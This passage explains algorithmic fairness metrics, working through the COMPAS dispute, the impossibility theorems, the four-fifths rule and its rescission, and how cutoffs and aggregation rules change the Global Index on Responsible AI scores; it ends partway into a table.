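Equal precision and calibration concern what a result means to the person reading it. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and 40% for another, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Calibration rules this out at every score, but equal precision only compares each group's flagged members as a whole. A calibrated model can still have unequal precision, because one group's flagged members may score just above the cutoff and the other's far above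 it.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people get similar treatment. Somebody has to choose a function d that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. Most of the moral disagreement is then about that choice, for example whether a gap in someone's employment history makes them a different kind of applicant. The results below are about comparisons between groups, so they don't apply to this definition.

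### Why the error rates come apart

The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN people have the outcome. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of them whom the model flags. The model then makes TPR × pN correct flags. If precision is 75%, every three correct flags come with one wrong one, and in general each correct flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

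FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

This holds for any yes-or-no classification with at least one correct flag, whether a machine or a person makes it. Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with precision of 75% and a TPR of 60% in both, but different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 150 |
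| All flags (75% correct) | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Among people without the outcome, the model is three times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B. It flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so it also fails demographic parity.

Closing the gap in false positive rates creates a gap in another metric. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean 150 wrong flags. To keep precision at 75%, the model would also need 450 correct flags, but only 250 people in group B have the outcome. Lowering group A's rate to 6.7% at the same precision leaves about 33 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, so the model would find only 20% of group A's true cases while still finding 60% of group B's. The remaining option is to give up equal precision. If the model finds 60% of true cases and wrongly flags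 20% of everyone else in both groups, it makes 150 correct and 150 wrong flags in group B. Precision is then 75% in group A and 50% in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic lay behind Northpointe's dispute over COMPAS with Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. Their *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and they counted any score of 5 or more as a flag.

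| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The charge of bias rested on the false positive rates, while Northpointe's defence rested on precision. Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova checked the same data and found that precision was about equal and the scores were roughly calibrated. She also confirmed the gap in error rates and explained that some gap was unavoidable because precision was similar but the base rates differed.

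Base rates alone did not determine the size of the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In the identity, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. For Black defendants, COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate, which raises the ratio by a factor of 1.38, and slightly better precision, which lowers it by a factor of 0.85. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups with equal precision, the ratio would have been 1.63, still large but well below the one ProPublica reported.

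Differences in criminal history and age explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

A flaw in ProPublica's data does little to weaken its main complaint. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset left too large a share of reoffenders in it, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the precision figures, which Northpointe's defence relied on, but made little difference to the false positive rates.

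### The impossibility results

Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision in both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The one exception of practical interest is 100% precision, which few real tools come close to. A tool with 100% precision never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and its false negative rates can also be equal, even if it misses many true cases.

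Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, with no cutoff involved. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in a strict sense, so that among people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The proof needs little more than school algebra. Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, which is 0.50 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average for people with it, the same in both groups as the conditions require. Then:

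Group A: 0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50

Group B: 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25

The first equation gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = 1 − 3x, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. For example, giving everybody the same score would meet all three conditions but be useless. Equal base rates therefore make this kind of fairness possible but do not guarantee that a given model has it. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

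Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but base rates of 50% and 25%, their selection rates differ by 0.25 × (TPR − FPR). The difference is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model does no better than random selection. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution within each outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

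People often state these results too broadly. For instance, demographic parity and equal precision are compatible. A model could flag 200 people in each of the imaginary groups and be right about 150 in each. But the absence of a flag would not mean the same thing in both groups, since 44% of the unflagged people in group A would have the outcome, compared with only 12.5% in group B. Calibrated scores can also coexist with equal error rates in the final decisions, if the decision rule treats the scores separately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when this is possible.

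Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, any finite list of fairness criteria that a model passes leaves out some criterion that it fails, even when base rates are equal. They represent the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks for a difference in one direction, so a finite list leaves some directions unchecked, and the whole difference may lie in those directions.

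The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the further criterion might concern something morally irrelevant, such as a difference in how far people live from the courthouse. The remaining difference also shrinks as the list grows, if the criteria are well chosen. In the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the best two criteria. But a company whose system has passed ten fairness tests still can't conclude that the system is fair in every respect.

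The impossibility results settled one part of the COMPAS dispute by showing that Northpointe could not have met both standards exactly by writing better code, unless its predictions were almost perfect. Mathematical proof cannot determine how large a gap is tolerable, which kind of error matters more, or whether arrests are an acceptable record of crime. Critics of the results have concentrated on these questions.

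### Allowing small gaps

In practice, hardly anyone insists on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if their three conditions hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or base rates nearly equal. But "nearly" can cover a wide range, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how wide in *The Possibility of Fairness*.

They began with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy, and allowed each to differ between groups by up to a margin m. If the base rates differ by g, and m is no more than half of g, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that remain achievable is 4m/g − 4m²/g². With a margin of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. Equal precision is harder to achieve than equal accuracy. They found no formula for it, so they counted solutions by computer. With a 5-point margin, solutions existed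 when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

However, a margin in percentage points can hide a large ratio. In the imaginary groups, a model could flag 240 people in A, 192 of them correctly, and 144 in B, 108 of them correctly. Precision is then 80% in A and 75% in B, the true positive rate is 38.4% and 43.2%, and the false positive rate is 9.6% and 4.8%. Every gap is within 5 points, but people without the outcome are twice as likely to be flagged in A as in B, which is about the disparity that caused the outcry over COMPAS. The model also finds a much smaller share of true cases than the 60% it found before.

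Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes, schooling, and American employment and travel. For each of 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and personal attribute, they looked for a set of people to flag that would satisfy all three constraints, and they succeeded in 29 cases. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. They found solutions for travel times by race, where the groups' base rates differed by 20.6 points, but none for Ukrainian-language exam results by sex, where the rates were much lower and differed by only 6.4 points.

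This test is limited because the search program already knew everyone's true outcome. It showed that a fair list of names existed, but a real model would have to find that list from past grades or payment records. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem. Their results are strong evidence that several metrics can sometimes be close to equal at the same time, but much weaker evidence of how often a developer could achieve this.

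Matsui Smola and Smola set a lower limit on the inequality that prediction produces between groups. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With base rates 25 points apart, a model with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% must have at least 10 points of inequality by this measure. The option of giving up equal precision, described earlier, has exactly 10 points, since it flags 40% of group A and 30% of group B with no gap in error rates. The minimum shrinks in proportion to the base-rate gap.

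Even strict parity sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), a model predicted a quantity for white and non-white people. Removing more than 90% of the gap between the two groups' predictions lowered R², the share of variation the model explains, by only 0.0078 from 0.58. Removing only about half of the gap avoided roughly 61% of that loss.

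A small error in one fairness property doesn't necessarily cause a large error in another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for keeping precision equal across groups when scores are calibrated. It also proves that when calibration is imperfect, the gap in precision is at most twice the largest calibration error. If no score is off by more than 3 points, precision can differ between groups by at most 6 points.

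### Choosing by who bears the error

Another response is to accept the conflict and consider whom each kind of mistake hurts. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a 12-month difference between the longest and shortest sentences, people who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average if they were Black. This gives defendants a good reason to care more about false positive rates than about precision.

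The priority changes when flagged people receive help. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils who might fail. A wrongly flagged pupil gets some unnecessary lessons, but a pupil the model misses may fail the year, so the false negative rate matters more. The same applies to the hospital programme for patients with complex illnesses. Officials also use some criminal justice risk tools to direct support to people after conviction, so even within one field the right metric depends on what they do with the flag.

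This approach narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it, because one decision can harm several people. A wrong flag means jail time for the defendant, while a missed reoffender may do far greater harm to someone else. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the cost of a missed case at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false alarm. An official who accepts the higher figures would flag more people, including more who would not have reoffended. Someone still has to decide whether public safety justifies that burden on defendants, and whether the burden may fall mainly on one group.

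Equality alone is also a poor guide to whether anyone is better off. Equalising false positives cut group A's true positive rate from 60% to 20% and benefited nobody in group B. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making some people worse off.

### Questioning the base rates

The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they make no assumption about where the data come from. But arrest records like those behind COMPAS miss many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

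If the chance of being caught differs between groups, every metric that uses the outcome may be wrong. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people in each imaginary group reoffend, but the police arrest every reoffender in group A and only half of those in group B. Group B's recorded base rate is then 25%, and the 750 members with no recorded reoffence include 250 reoffenders. The model flagged 150 of the 250 recorded reoffenders and 50 of the other 750 people, so it found between 150 and 200 of the group's 500 real reoffenders. Its true TPR in group B is therefore 30% to 40%, compared with 60% in group A. Because the recorded TPR is 60% in both groups, an auditor would miss a gap of at least 20 points.

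Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recorded outcome. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a related argument from European law and recommend "bias transforming" metrics, which do not treat the existing state of society as a neutral starting point. But some differences in base rates are real, and no fairness formula can distinguish these from apparent ones. A hospital that ignored a real difference in how common a disease was would send care to the wrong people.

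Base rates can also respond to the rule. If a lender rewards careful borrowing, more people may borrow carefully. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that in a model where people react this way, a designer can achieve equal error rates and equal precision together, even when groups face quite different costs. The counting identity still holds, so unless the rule produces no false positives, it has to make the groups' base rates equal. To use such a rule, an agency would need to know how each group would respond, which is usually much harder to find out than the error rates.

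### Can a formula decide what is lawful?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European Union law does not require any particular fairness metric, so developers cannot rely on it to make these choices for them. The paper mainly concerns indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The accused can then try to justify the rule.

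Judges have to make choices at almost every stage, including who belongs in the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, which statistics to admit and how large a disparity is too large. Their answers depend on the type of harm, on whether the group is a minority, and on the country's history of injustice. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and think legislators deliberately wrote the directives in general terms so that courts could take these factors into account. A developer who fixes a metric and a threshold in code is making a decision that belongs to a judge.

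They nevertheless propose a metric of their own, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who were turned down with its share of those who were accepted, within categories that might explain the difference. Their argument can be tested on an employer with two kinds of job:

| | Men who apply | Men interviewed | Women who apply | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
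| Warehouse jobs | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Office jobs | 100 | 20 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Total | 400 | 170 (42.5%) | 400 | 110 (27.5%) |

Overall, women are 56% of rejected applicants and 39% of those interviewed. Within each kind of job the two shares are identical, so the disparity disappears. The right comparison depends on why so few women applied for warehouse work. If they preferred office jobs, the employer has a good defence, but if its advertisements steered them towards office jobs, the comparison within each kind of job misses the discrimination. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the formula can't distinguish them.

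The example supports the claim that no fixed formula can decide a case, but it gives no reason to avoid using formulas as evidence. A standard calculation would help a judge see where to look, much as the American 80% rule can prompt closer scrutiny. Wachter and colleagues want this too, though the title of their article is more sweeping than their proposal. They also warn that too much flexibility could let companies pick the metric that makes them look best. That risk is greater with algorithms than with human managers, since a rejected applicant may never learn how the system treated anyone else.

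Later research mostly agrees that context matters but adds little direct evidence. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained several models under fairness constraints and examined them with conditional demographic disparity. They concluded that AI-assisted decisions can be legally fair depending on the case and the justification, but called their results preliminary. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the law matches some technical notions of fairness but not others.

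Unlike Chouldechova's impossibility result, which follows from a counting identity that no law can change, this argument depends on how European legislators and judges have chosen to work. They could change that by adopting a numerical threshold.

### Scores that cannot reach their own limits

Even after people agree on a definition and a metric, they may misread the score. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* examines fairness metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, jobs or scientific papers. Many of these metrics nominally run from 0 for the fairest result to 1 for the least fair, but no possible set of recommendations scores a 0 or a 1. If the possible scores run only from 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks like the midpoint but is two-thirds of the way from the fairest possible result to the least fair.

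Suppose a website has 100 job advertisements and ten users, shows each user five different advertisements, and measures inequality of exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when every advertisement gets equal exposure. The site has only 50 places to fill, so at least half of the advertisements must go unseen. The fairest possible arrangement shows 50 advertisements once each and scores 0.5, while the least fair shows the same five to everybody and scores 0.95. A manager who set a target of 0.2 would therefore be asking for something the site could not achieve.

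Some fairness metrics stay close to 0 however unfair the recommendations are, so almost any system looks fair. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* offers corrected versions that rescale scores so that 0 is the fairest reachable result and 1 is the least fair. The correction requires knowing both extremes, and for some metrics nobody has worked out which recommendations would produce them.

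## How scores change when cutoffs, weights and averages change

A fairness score can change when its maker rescales it or picks a different cutoff, weight or averaging rule, even if the system being scored stays the same. Researchers can measure the effect of these choices by changing one and recalculating the score from the same data. If a pass becomes a fail, the result depended on the scorer's choices as well as on the system.

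A hiring system's decision cutoff determines who gets an interview, so moving it changes the impact ratio. Moving the acceptance threshold for that ratio changes only whether the system passes, not any applicant's result.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure had an "adverse impact" on a group. An employer with a lower ratio could still defend the procedure as lawful by showing that it was related to the job and necessary for the business.

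The agencies described the figure as a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on only a few applicants.

The federal government is withdrawing its support for the rule. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which covers apparently neutral practices that exclude one group more than another. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that the guidelines' approach was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

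On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) says the vote approved a final rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the agency expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and had said the change would not affect how other agencies applied the guidelines.

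TrustList adds that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, so they still have a reason to calculate the ratio. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools also use the ratio. But employers lose the EEOC's cutoff for telling a worrying ratio from a tolerable one.

The EEOC also plans to drop the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. This could matter more for measurement, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how many people in each group applied and how many got through. An employer that stops keeping those figures makes its system harder to challenge.

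### Small groups, extra groups and several stages

A single decision changes the impact ratio less when groups are larger. An employer that interviews 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women passes with a ratio of 0.8, but rejecting one more woman would have lowered it to 0.6. With 1,000 women and the same interview rate for men, one decision about a woman would change the ratio by only 0.002.

In small groups, chance alone can make a fair employer fail the four-fifths test. Imagine an employer that treats men and women alike by tossing a coin to decide whether to interview each applicant. With ten applicants of each sex, one sex's interview rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's in 56% of hiring rounds. With 100 of each, this would happen in about 12% of rounds, and with 1,000 of each, almost never. An unfair employer can also pass by luck. If men have a 50% chance of an interview and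 women 35%, the true ratio is 0.7, but with 100 applicants of each sex, the observed ratio would reach 0.8 about one time in five.

With very large groups, a gap can pass even when it is far too big to be due to chance. An employer that interviews 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82, although 900 more women would have got interviews at the men's rate. Auditors could help readers avoid both mistakes by reporting group sizes and a margin of error next to the ratio. The 1978 exceptions served much the same purpose, but a dashboard that shows only a green or red light omits them.

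The ratio also depends on which groups the auditor includes. The imaginary warehouse company interviewed 25% of men and 20% of women. Suppose it adds a third category for applicants who describe themselves as non-binary. There are five of them, and it interviewed two. Their 40% rate becomes the new benchmark, so the men's ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.63 and the women's from 0.80 to 0.50. Two interview decisions in a very small group have lowered both ratios, although no applicant's result has changed.

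Hiring often has several stages, and an employer can pass at each one and still fail overall. If applicants must get through a CV screen, an online test and an interview, and each has a ratio of 0.85, the ratio from application to job offer is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61. A supplier that sells only the CV screen can still truthfully advertise that its product passes.

### Moving the decision cutoff

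Another employer ranks applicants with a model and interviews everyone above a cutoff. At a low cutoff it interviews 50% of men and 45% of women, so the ratio is 0.90. At a higher cutoff it interviews 20% of men and 12% of women, so the ratio is 0.60. With the same model and applicants, the system passes the four-fifths rule at the lower cutoff and fails it at the higher one.

The reason is that small differences between groups become larger, in proportion, among the highest scorers. Suppose men's and women's marks both follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is lower by an eighth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely marks are spread). Few people would notice such a gap on a chart. The ratio nevertheless falls steadily as the employer becomes more selective:

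| Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.71 |

The steeper fall to 0.60 in the first example would occur if the women's marks were also about a fifth less spread out than the men's, so that fewer women had very high marks.

A single impact ratio therefore describes a model at one cutoff. A developer who tests a hiring model at a cutoff that passes half the applicants learns little about the ratio for a customer who plans to interview one in a hundred. The customer could also lower the cutoff to pass an audit and then reject the extra applicants at a later stage, which would improve the first-stage ratio without getting any more women hired. A curve of impact ratios across all the cutoffs a customer might use would be more informative and harder to manipulate.

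Counting rejections instead of approvals can also change how fair a decision process looks. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which looks excellent. But the bank rejects 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. Both calculations are correct, but someone who cares mostly about refusals, perhaps because a refused borrower has nowhere else to go, has good reason to prefer the comparison of refusal rates.

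Auditors also have to choose between a ratio and a simple difference. One employer interviews 60% of men and 50% of women, while another interviews 2.0% of men and 1.5% of women. The first has the better ratio (0.83 against 0.75) but a much larger difference (10 percentage points against half a point). If women were interviewed at the same rate as men, the first employer would interview 100 more of every 1,000 women who apply, and the second would interview five more. But a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter lower than a man's at the second employer, compared with a sixth lower at the first.

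### Three ways to combine the same scores

Averaging raises a similar problem, because different rules can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose system A scores 90 for fairness, 90 for transparency and 20 for accountability, and system B scores 65 on all three. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, puts A ahead by 66.7 to 65. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, puts B ahead by 65 to 54.5. The minimum rule, which takes the lowest score, also puts B ahead, by 65 to 20.

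| Rule | System A (90, 90, 20) | System B (65, 65, 65) | A's gain if its 20 rises to 30 | A's gain if one 90 rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66.7 | 65 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 65 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Minimum | 20 | 65 | 10 | 0 |

System A wins under the arithmetic mean but loses under the geometric mean and the minimum, because the three rules differ in how far strong scores can make up for a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, they can make up for it fully. Under the geometric mean, they can do so only in part, and the weaker the score, the harder it is to offset. Under the minimum, they can't offset it at all.

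The last two columns matter if developers try to raise their scores. Under an arithmetic mean, a developer gains as much from improving its best result as its worst, so it will probably work on whichever is easier. Under the geometric mean, improving the worst result raises the score about four times as much as improving the best. Under the minimum, the score doesn't rise until the developer improves its weakest area.

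The choice between the two means matters much less when a company's scores are fairly even. The warehouse company's three lines of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 average 0.70 with either mean. An impact ratio of 0.50 with two other lines at 0.80 also has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, and its geometric mean is 0.68. In this range, the geometric mean lowers the score too little to stop strong disclosure from hiding a bad impact ratio. A company that wants to prevent this would do better to set a separate minimum for each line.

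The stricter rules also have drawbacks. The minimum gives the same score to a system with 90, 90 and 20 as to one with 20, 20 and 20, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. It also depends entirely on one measurement. If a mistake makes the lowest score ten points too low, the total is ten points too low, whereas an arithmetic mean of three scores would be off by only 3.3. With the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole result zero. The warehouse company gave itself a zero for accountability if it took 30 days to answer complaints, so at 30 days its composite would also be zero, however fair its interviews were. If it had set the zero at 60 days, the same 30-day response time would still leave it with a respectable total.

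The right rule depends on whether the items can substitute for one another. Adding up two staff training courses makes sense because they may be interchangeable, but good records and an outside tribunal can't replace each other.

### How a country earns points for a law

The Global Index on Responsible AI applies rules of this kind to 135 countries and territories. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, publishes the index to show how well governments are preparing to govern AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in enough detail for outsiders to recalculate parts of it. For the second edition, researchers in each country looked for evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed 376 laws and other policy documents, 828 government programmes and 615 projects by civil society organisations.

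Of the 38 indicators, 17 rate government policy on topics such as transparency, children's rights and public procurement, and five rate the involvement of civil society. Another 15 draw on existing statistics about background conditions, such as the rule of law and internet access. The last is a penalty based on the number of cases in which a government has used AI in ways the team considers unacceptable.

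Each policy indicator has up to 22 raw points, which the team converts to a scale of 0 to 100. Laws, strategies and similar documents earn up to 16 points, and programmes earn 2 points each, up to 6. Of the 16 points, up to 12 depend on the type of document. A guideline gets 7, a draft 1, and no document 0. The other 4 depend on whether the document applies across sectors, whether the public was consulted, whether there are bodies and plans to carry it out, and how much of the topic it covers, with one point for each.

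Some invented cases show how these points trade off. The law in these cases applies across sectors, came after a consultation, has a body to run it but no monitoring, and covers half of its topic.

| What the country has on one topic | Raw points out of 22 | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A binding law of the top-scoring type, with no programmes | 15 | 68 |
| A guideline covering half the topic, with three programmes | 14.5 | 66 |
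| Three programmes and no document | 6 | 27 |
| The same law and the same guideline, with no programmes | 11.75 | 53 |

The formula gives the first two rows almost equal scores, although one country has a law it has done nothing to carry out and the other has programmes but no law. Some people would rank the law far higher because a citizen might be able to enforce it, while others would prefer the programmes because they are in place.

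More oddly, the last row shows that a country with a strong law can lose 15 points by adding a weaker guideline. When a country has two documents on a topic, the team averages their scores because it assumes the documents complement each other. The guideline might lead to new programmes that raise the score again by as much, but on its own it lowers the score of a country that has done more. Using only the higher of the two scores would avoid this.

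Legal force adds little to a score. In the top category, a binding document earns 12 points and a non-binding one 11, a difference worth 4.5 points out of 100 on that indicator. But the shortage of binding rules is one of the main findings of the accompanying report, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Among cases where a country had a document on one of the index's topics, 78% in developing countries involved a non-binding one, compared with 42% in developed countries. A reader concerned about this shortage might want legal force to be worth much more than one point.

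Two further rules lower a document's score when its coverage has gaps. If the document exempts defence and security, the team multiplies its score by 0.9. If it is the country's only document on the topic and covers, say, public bodies but not companies, the team halves its score. The team stops halving the score once the country has a second document, even a draft. For example, a country whose only document is a 14-point law that binds only public bodies scores 7 on the topic. If it adds a draft worth 2 points, it scores 8, the average of 14 and 2.

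### Weights of 60, 10 and 30

The team sorts the policy, civil society and background indicators into five areas: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. In each area, policy counts for 60% of the score, civil society for 10% and background conditions for 30%. A country's raw score is the plain average of its five area scores.

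These weights determine how much a low score on one part reduces the total. If a country scores 90 on two of the three parts and 20 on the third in every area, its raw score is 83 when the 20 is for civil society, 69 when it is for background conditions and 48 when it is for policy. A government that shut civil society out altogether could lose no more than 10 points from its raw score, and it could offset a 10-point fall in its civil society score with fewer than two extra points for policy.

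The weights grew out of an exercise for the first edition, in which members of the core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index. Adeleke and colleagues keep civil society's share low, at 10%, because they think it influences policy only indirectly and because they find the data on it less consistent across countries. Giving less weight to inconsistent data is statistically sensible, but readers will probably conclude from the 10% that civil society matters little, when the figure partly reflects how hard it is to measure.

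The weight for policy is based on the assumption that government action is the main driver of responsible AI. That may be correct, but the index cannot be used to test it because none of the 38 indicators measures whether people end up better protected.

Grouping the indicators creates further weights that nobody chose directly. Each area counts for a fifth of the total however many indicators it has, so an indicator with few companions counts for more:

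| Indicator | Share of the raw score |
|---|---|
| AI policy on gender equality | 4% |
| AI policy on fairness and non-discrimination | 3% |
| Share of electricity from low-carbon sources | 3% |
| Civil society's work on trust and safety | 2% |
| General data protection and privacy | 1.2% |

Low-carbon electricity counts as much towards a country's score as its policy on algorithmic discrimination, and two and a half times as much as its data protection, though much of that electricity may come from dams built long before AI. Electricity is somewhat relevant because data centres use a lot of it, but anyone asked to weigh these factors directly would be very unlikely to choose these proportions.

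The policy indicators and background statistics also use different scales. A policy indicator score of 100 means full marks on a fixed list of points. The team scales the background statistics from 0 for the lowest country in the sample to 100 for the highest. A country's background score can fall because another country has improved, and removing the lowest or highest country from the sample would change other countries' scores.

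### A penalty for unacceptable uses

Adeleke and colleagues add the penalty at the end so that good results elsewhere cannot fully offset a government's misuse of AI. They look for cases in seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring, influence operations and discriminatory public services. One documented case multiplies a country's score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. A country with a raw score of 80 falls to 76.8 with one case and to 72 with four. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries.

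Multiplying at the end is stricter than adding another indicator to the average, but a country can still offset documented cases with higher scores elsewhere. The country that fell from 80 to 76.8 could return to 80 by raising its policy scores by about 5.6 points. With four cases it would need about 15 more points, which is difficult but possible. Only a cap, such as a rule that no government with a documented case can score above 50, would prevent such offsetting.

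The penalty is also smallest for the countries with the lowest raw scores. One case takes 3.2 points from a country with a raw score of 80 but only 1.2 from a country with a raw score of 30. Each further case takes away less than the one before, and a fifth would take away nothing, though no country in the current data has more than four. The penalty doesn't depend on severity, so a city's discriminatory benefits software and a nationwide surveillance system each count as one case.

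Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country responsible for serious violations "may still score relatively well on other governance dimensions". They say the index is meant to track commitments and progress, and they intend to refine the method. A larger penalty might fall mostly on the more open countries, because the evidence consists of public reports, and misuse is less likely to come to light where journalists and campaigners cannot work freely.

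### Testing the ranking under 47 sets of rules

The index's robustness audit recalculates the ranking under other defensible rules, and Adeleke and colleagues report 47 versions. Forty-two combine seven ways of rescaling the indicators, three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two ways of averaging the three parts (arithmetic and geometric). The other five ignore how far apart the countries are and use only their order, as in an election where voters rank the candidates.

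Changing the rescaling method while keeping the arithmetic mean made little difference. Changing the weights mattered more, especially making them equal, because equal weights cut policy's share of the score from 60% to a third and more than triple civil society's. Switching to the geometric mean had the largest effect, particularly with equal weights.

The audit used a milder version of the geometric mean. To avoid zeros, the team added 50 to each of the three parts before averaging and subtracted 50 afterwards. For a country that scores 60 for policy, 0 for civil society and 60 for background conditions, the index's arithmetic mean gives 54. A true geometric mean with the same weights would give 0, while the audit's version gives about 52. Even this milder version changed the ranking more than almost anything else the team tried. Adeleke and colleagues attribute this to the many zeros in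 the survey data and the many countries with very uneven results.

The published ranges leave the geometric mean out. They come from 15 versions that use an arithmetic mean and the simpler kinds of rescaling, and for each country the team also dropped the highest and lowest rank. Some of the ranges are still wide:

| Country | Published rank | Range in the remaining 13 versions |
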